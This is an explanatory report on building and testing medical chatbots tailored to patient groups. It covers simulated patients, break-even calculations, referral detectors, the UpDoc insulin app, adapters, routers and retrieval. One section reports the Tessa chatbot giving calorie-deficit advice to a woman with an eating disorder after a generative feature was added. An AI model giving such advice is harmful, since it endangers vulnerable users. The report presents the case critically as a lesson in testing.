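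Matos and colleagues built a simulator with separate settings for medical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and style, so a test can change how a patient speaks while keeping the illness the same. They tested four language models with five types of patient and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians, and found that communication style could significantly change how urgent a model judged a case to be.

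Like the MIT and ChatGPT Health tests, this one did not compare a tailored model with the general model it came from. The three tests show that chatbots can be fragile, but not whether tailoring causes or reduces that fragility.

Fifteen graders tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is impressive, but an overall figure can hide a poor imitation of a small group. If 10% of the simulated patients had limited English, and graders judged 75% of those conversations correctly and 53% of the rest, overall accuracy would still be about 55%.

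There is some evidence that simulators imitate disadvantaged groups less well. Seshadri and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who used a shop's customer-service chatbot. The simulated customers were least accurate at representing speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Returning a purchase is very different from describing chest pain, so the size of the gap may not carry over to medicine. But a clinic that tests its chatbot on simulated patients could get its least accurate results for the groups whose results it most needs to check.

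More detailed simulators can fix some of these problems. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) builds on PatientSim, which varies a simulated patient's language skills, personality, memory and confusion. It can also make the patient vague, so she might say that her sugar has "been bad" and give a number only if the chatbot asks. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated users reveal symptoms gradually, over up to ten turns, and play down or dispute the risk. *SIM-UT* tested three triage chatbots in WhatsApp, and clinicians needed only a chatbot's phone number to run a test. This tests the product patients use, including its filters and standing instructions, as well as the underlying model.

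A simulator can also record why a chatbot went wrong. *ELICITED* (2026) describes simulated patients built from health records, with a log of which facts the chatbot obtained and when. The log distinguishes a chatbot that never asked about a symptom from one that asked but still gave the wrong advice.

That distinction could help the insulin clinic explain a trade-off as well as detect it. Its fine-tuned model might treat every patient as having type 2 diabetes, because everyone in the training data had it. If the general model asks about the type of diabetes in 70% of conversations and the tailored one in 40%, the clinic has found a likely reason for the worse advice to the man with type 1. It could then add training examples in which the assistant asks which type the patient has.

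Simulated patients are better for finding failures than for estimating how common those failures are, since the developer decides how often each kind of patient appears. Before relying on a simulated result for a group, the clinic should compare it with real conversations from that group, graded in the same way. The clinic's chat logs are a convenient source, but they contain few messages from people who gave up on the chatbot and none from people who never tried it, so staff would have to invite some of those people to take part in the testing.

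## Limiting scope, referring patients onward and combining models

After testing both models, the clinic has to decide which one to offer, and to whom. A tailored model that helps most users can still be the wrong choice if it seriously harms a few others. The clinic can also choose not to offer the tailored model to those people, or combine it with a general one.

### When a narrow model is the better choice

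Suppose a share *q* of the chatbot's users come from outside the intended group. Compared with the general model, the tailored model gives *g* more acceptable answers per 100 questions from the group, and *l* fewer per 100 from outside it. If an error outside the group is *c* times as costly as one inside, the tailored model is the better choice when

(1 − *q*)*g* > *qcl*, or *q* < *g*/(*g* + *cl*)

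The fraction on the right is the break-even share, the largest share of outside users at which tailoring is still worthwhile. The table illustrates it with the Brazilian guideline experiment. Here *g* is the gain on true/false statements about the guidelines and *l* is the loss on the outside tests, both in percentage points, when one language model wrote the training text.

| Method | *g* | *l* | Break-even share, *c* = 1 | Break-even share, *c* = 10 |
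|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.2 | 1.9 | 84% | 35% |
| LoRA | 7.8 | 6.0 | 57% | 12% |

If a fifth of users came from outside the target patient group and errors were ten times as harmful for them, full fine-tuning would still be worthwhile, but LoRA would not.

Clinics should not take these limits literally, however, because benchmark points don't measure harm to patients. One of the outside tests, for example, consisted of university entrance exams. The limits also depend on the choice of in-group test. On open-ended questions, LoRA gained 37.3 points instead of 7.8, which would raise its break-even share at *c* = 10 from 12% to 38%.

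The ratio *c*, which measures how much worse an error is for an outside patient than for an intended one, is the hardest number to estimate, and it differs between outside groups. An error for one of the clinic's intended patients might mean another week of slightly high blood sugar, while leaving out ketone testing could put the man with type 1 diabetes in intensive care. Suppose people like him make up only 2% of users and have a *c* of 100. With LoRA's figures, the benefit to everyone else is 0.98 × 7.8 ≈ 7.6, and the harm to the 2% is 0.02 × 100 × 6.0 = 12. The clinic should therefore calculate the harm for each group separately and add up the results.

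### Finding the people outside the group

The formula assumes everyone gets the same model. If a clinic instead limits the chatbot to one patient group, it has to define that group, detect who falls outside it and refer them to someone who can help.

For the insulin clinic, the definition of the patient group should exclude pregnant patients, people with eating disorders and people with type 1 diabetes. To detect these patients, the chatbot can ask questions at the start, check their records and look for clues in their messages. It has to keep checking, since a patient may become pregnant after signing up. For a referral to be useful, the chatbot should name the right service and tell the patient how soon to call.

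Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 users, 10% of them outside the group. Its detector catches 90% of the outsiders and wrongly flags 5% of the intended patients:

| Users | Referred | Stay with the chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the group | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Inside the group | 4,500 | 85,500 | 90,000 |

Among the people who are not referred, the share from outside the intended patient group falls from 10% to about 1.2%, but 1,000 of these outsiders still get advice meant for other patients. A third of the referrals are unnecessary, and if each takes a nurse ten minutes, those unnecessary referrals take 750 hours.

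A more sensitive setting might catch 99% of outsiders but wrongly flag 20% of intended patients. It would miss 100 outsiders and refer 18,000 intended patients needlessly, making 15 extra needless referrals for each additional outsider it catches. That is worthwhile if missing an outsider does more than 15 times as much harm as a needless referral. Patients who have phoned the clinic needlessly may also ignore the next referral.

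A detector can catch 90% of out-of-scope patients overall and still miss most of one group. For example, if it catches 96% of 9,000 patients with type 1 diabetes and 36% of 1,000 pregnant patients, it catches 90% overall, but 640 of the 1,000 patients it misses are pregnant.

Even an imperfect detector can greatly raise the break-even share. Let *s* be the share of outsiders it catches and *f* its false alarm rate, and suppose everyone it flags gets the general model. Tailoring then pays when

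(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*g* > *q*(1 − *s*)*cl*

With the detector in the table and LoRA's figures at *c* = 10, the limit rises from 12% to 55%.

### UpDoc, an insulin app for one group

A product similar to the insulin clinic's assistant already exists. In June, UpDoc (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its insulin app, which the company called the first medical device with patient-facing large language models. The clearance, in a letter dated 23 December 2025, is narrower than the platform UpDoc describes, which also arranges laboratory tests and coordinates care teams. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* covers only prescription use, to give insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. It excludes patients with type 1 diabetes and does not mention language models.

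The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for changing the dose. The software calculates each new dose from those settings. Patients type or speak their readings, meals, doses and symptoms, and the app gives them the resulting instructions.

UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes further limits. By default, a single change cannot exceed 20% of the dose. If a patient reports a symptom that her treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention. The app thus detects some of the patients who need other care and refers them.

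Calculating the dose by a fixed rule also limits the harm unusual wording can do. A misspelt message cannot change the rule, but it could still lead the app to record 108 instead of 180 and calculate the dose from the wrong number.

UpDoc did no clinical testing for its application to the FDA, which judged the app substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin-dosing system already on the market. UpDoc tested the software, its security and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but the decision summary includes no error rate for the conversations.

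The June announcement also mentions a Stanford trial led by the company's founders. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 English-speaking adults with type 2 diabetes to a voice assistant or usual care for eight weeks. Thirteen of the 16 people given the assistant reached their blood sugar target, compared with four of the 16 given usual care.

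That is a large difference, but the assistant followed fixed rules on an Amazon smart speaker, so the result is weak evidence of how a language model would perform. The assistant also changed doses 7.3 times on average, against 1.6 times in usual care, which may explain most of the benefit. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with only 16 users, the true rate over eight weeks could be as high as 17%.

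The pregnant woman would depend heavily on her clinician. Type 1 diabetes is the only exclusion in the decision summary, so a pregnant adult with type 2 diabetes still fits the approved use. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (2024) for a similar app from Amalgam Rx also excludes gestational diabetes, but that begins during pregnancy, and she already had diabetes. Her clinician can set a lower target in UpDoc once he learns of the pregnancy. But pregnancy is not a symptom, so if she conceives after he sets up the plan, the lock may never trigger.

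The FDA also agreed in advance to let UpDoc make some changes without a new application, such as adding Spanish or Mandarin, adjusting the default target and redefining symptoms. Each change must pass every automated test, with no unit-conversion errors, and experts must review it. Automated tests suit a fixed dosing rule well, but it is much harder to test whether the app will understand all the ways a Spanish speaker might describe low blood sugar.

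Other insulin apps leave less to the clinician. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) describes an app that uses data from a continuous glucose monitor to recommend dose changes directly to adults with type 2 diabetes. No clinician has to configure the initial settings or approve each change. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical system. When clinicians are less involved, the software has to do more to detect that a patient no longer belongs to the intended group.

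### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

A chatbot can also harm the people it was designed for. The designers of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, wrote all its replies in advance, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* also describes writing the conversations by hand and refining them. Tessa's programme of eight ten-minute conversations reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women with an average age of 21, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*.

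In spring 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) decided to close its helpline and promoted Tessa as a resource. That probably widened Tessa's audience from people at risk to include people who were already ill. Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had meanwhile added a feature that could generate new replies.

Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It went on to tell her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is ordinary weight-loss advice for many people, but a focus on weight loss can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots, and Fortune (2023) quoted NEDA's admission that the chatbot may have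 given harmful information.

The two organisations disagreed about who was responsible. Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the new feature. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told NEDA about the feature and that NEDA would not have approved it.

A filter on who could use Tessa would not have prevented this, because NEDA was trying to help people with eating disorders. Restricting Tessa to prewritten replies would have prevented Maxwell's conversation, but the update removed that restriction.

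Prewritten replies can be harmful too. In October 2022, Tessa advised the head of another eating-disorder organisation to choose healthy snacks over crisps. Cass said this reply came from a script, though Tessa's original designers denied writing it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* reports that Tessa also contained a proprietary AI algorithm, even though researchers had described it as rule-based. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities. A clinic that buys a chatbot should therefore retest it on the patient group's most dangerous questions whenever the supplier changes the software.

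### Switchable adapters

A clinic can also keep a general model and add something specialised only when a question needs it. A pregnant woman with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease is a difficult case for any such system, because her pregnancy may call for faster insulin increases and her kidney disease for slower ones.

One option is to train an adapter for each group and activate the right one for each question. In *Adaptive Minds*, Shekar and Krishnan (2025) gave a general model a description of each adapter and let the model choose. With 30 adapters, it chose a suitable one for 59 of 60 test questions, compared with 19 for keyword matching. Some adapters overlapped, and Shekar and Krishnan counted any reasonable choice as correct.

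People outside all the groups lose nothing if the system recognises them and switches every adapter off. But a badly trained adapter can give worse answers than the general model, as Shekar and Krishnan observed in some cases. Their method also works only if the subject is clear from the question, and the type of diabetes may not be clear from a message about high blood sugar. The clinic would have to choose the adapter from the patient's profile or have the chatbot ask first.

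For the pregnant woman with kidney disease, a single adapter covers only half of her situation. Activating both gives a layer the weights

*W* = *W*₀ + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂

The clinic trained the two adapters separately, so it has no reason to expect good advice from adding them together. Manzari and colleagues' router can activate several adapters at once, but their weights always add up to one, so if it splits the weight equally between two, each has half the effect it would have alone.

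Shekar and Krishnan's system can instead consult several adapters in turn and have the general model combine their answers. It does this mainly when the general model is very uncertain about the first 16 words or word pieces of its reply. But a model can be confident and wrong about a patient with two conditions, in which case the system would consult only one adapter.

### Routing between specialist models

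A router can also choose between complete models. *MedRouter* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared six medical models, each with about 4 to 8 billion weights, on eight sets of medical questions. The best single model answered 42.5% correctly, and picking the best model for each set raised this to only 43.6%. But on 64.3% of the questions, at least one of the six models was right, so a perfect router that chose a model for each question could reach that score.

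Luck probably accounts for part of that gap. If six models picked answers at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 82% of the time. This calculation does not apply directly, because not all of the tests were multiple choice and only three of the models could process images. But it shows that one right answer among six is weak evidence that any of the models has the relevant knowledge.

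Their router calculates a separate score between 0 and 1 for each specialist and consults all those that score at least 0.5. A small general model then reads the specialists' answers and writes the reply. In the final stage of training, the router earns the reward

*R* = *C*₁ − ½*C*₀

where *C*₁ is 1 if the reply is correct with the specialists' help and 0 if it is wrong, and *C*₀ is the same for the general model without help. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right answer costs ½. With two different general models, the system scored 45.9% and 46.1%, only slightly better than picking the best specialist for each set of questions.

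All the models keep their original weights, and the separate scores let the router use both a pregnancy specialist model and a kidney specialist model for the same woman. If one recommends raising her dose sooner and the other recommends waiting, the general model has to resolve the disagreement, and in this study it had only about 2 billion weights.

The router always consults at least one specialist, even when none reaches a score of 0.5. A clinic should treat such low scores as a reason to refer the patient to a person.

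### Combining models word by word

A program can run several models side by side and combine their probabilities for each next word. A plain average works badly when one model is much weaker. In *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) averaged the probabilities from a recent general model and an older clinical one. The combination did worse than the general model alone on 9 of 12 measures.

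Their own method, CAPT, adds only the changes that clinical training made to the older model. It runs the general model, the clinical model and the version of the clinical model from before its medical training. For each of the general model's 20 most probable next words, it calculates

score = log *p*(general) + log *p*(clinical) − log *p*(before)

and picks the word with the highest score. Suppose the general model gives "raise" a probability of 50% and "phone" 30%. Clinical training left "raise" at 20% in the older model but increased "phone" from 10% to 40%. The correction therefore multiplies "phone" by four, to 1.2, and leaves "raise" at 0.5, so the program picks "phone".

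CAPT did better than the general model on 8 of the 12 measures, though mostly by small margins. An automatic grader rated 56.7% of its radiology report summaries free of risk, down from 65.0%. The correction mainly affected the style of clinical notes and terms for clinical decisions, and hardly changed the probabilities of words for diagnoses. All the tasks used clinical documents, so the benefit for patients' questions is unknown.

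CAPT leaves all three models unchanged, and a developer can switch the correction off to get the general model's answers back. But CAPT cannot introduce a word outside the general model's top 20.

A developer could add a separate correction for each of a patient's conditions, but the corrections might cancel out. For the pregnant woman with kidney disease, a pregnancy model might make "sooner" four times as probable and a kidney model might make it a quarter as probable. Together they would leave its probability unchanged, so she would get the general model's standard schedule, as if she had neither condition.

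### Retrieving guidelines for the group

With retrieval, the clinic tailors the documents instead of the model. Aguzzi, Magnini and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots*, built a chatbot of this kind for people with high blood pressure. A program converts the patient's question into a list of numbers, *u*, and each stored passage into another list, *v*. It then ranks the passages by their similarity to the question,

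cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which is 1 when both lists point in the same direction.

The researchers had expanded the collection from 315 questions with answers to 1,473 with the help of GPT-4. Retrieval significantly improved some small models, such as Gemma 3, but made little difference to newer ones such as Qwen 3. The test used only 21 questions from the same collection, so the program could nearly always find a suitable passage. Real patients will ask about things the collection does not cover.

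The most similar passage can also be wrong for the patient. If a pregnant woman asks about blood pressure tablets without mentioning her pregnancy, the best match may recommend an ACE inhibitor, a common type that can harm the foetus. A program that always returns the closest few passages will return them even when none applies to her.

To reduce this risk, the clinic can label each passage with the patients it applies to and have the program search only those that fit the patient's profile. For the woman with kidney disease, the program would search for passages about pregnancy, kidney disease or both. Passages about two conditions together will often be missing, because eight conditions make 28 pairs and few clinics have written guidance for all of them.

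If the pregnancy passage recommends faster increases and the kidney passage slower ones, the input contains both recommendations. The clinic can instruct the model to refer the patient when passages disagree, and staff can read the passages to find out what went wrong. They have no comparable way to inspect a conflict between two adapters.

### Testing a suggestion on a single patient

Group data often cannot show which of two reasonable treatments is better for one person. Konigorski and colleagues therefore propose combining a general model with single-patient (N-of-1) trials. The model ranks the treatments and estimates its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is too high, the patient tries the leading options in alternating periods and records the results. The analysis starts from what works for most people and gives the patient's own results more weight as they accumulate, much as partial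 pooling does for a subgroup.

For example, a patient and her clinician might want to know whether a morning or a bedtime injection gives her lower readings before breakfast. She alternates every two weeks for eight weeks, which gives her 28 readings for each schedule. If her readings vary with a standard deviation of 25 milligrams per decilitre, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/28) ≈ 6.7. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 19 milligrams per decilitre. Insulin from the old schedule affects the first days of each period, so she should discard those readings, which makes the trial somewhat less sensitive.

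The trial leaves everyone else's answers unchanged. It also suits a patient who belongs to several groups, because she compares her own results under each treatment and doesn't need data from a matching group. But her condition has to be fairly stable, and the treatments have to work quickly and wear off. The pregnant woman's insulin needs keep rising, so a difference between two periods could come from the pregnancy instead of the treatment. Clinicians also shouldn't let a patient try a dangerous dose to find out whether it suits her.

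Konigorski and colleagues also suggest testing the chatbot itself in this way, for instance with and without its memory of past chats. The outcomes they mention include satisfaction and engagement. Both are poor measures of medical advice, and blood sugar would be a better one, because a patient may be very satisfied with false reassurance.

Personal adjustments need testing because they don't always help. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues of an insulin calculator that adapts to each user. Adults with type 1 diabetes used it for 12 weeks and an ordinary calculator for another 12, in random order. Among the 33 participants analysed, the share of daytime spent in the target range rose by 0.1 percentage points with the adaptive calculator and 1.9 with the ordinary one,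 a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants accepted fewer of the adaptive calculator's meal doses (78.7% compared with 93.5%), so it might have worked better if they had followed its doses more often.
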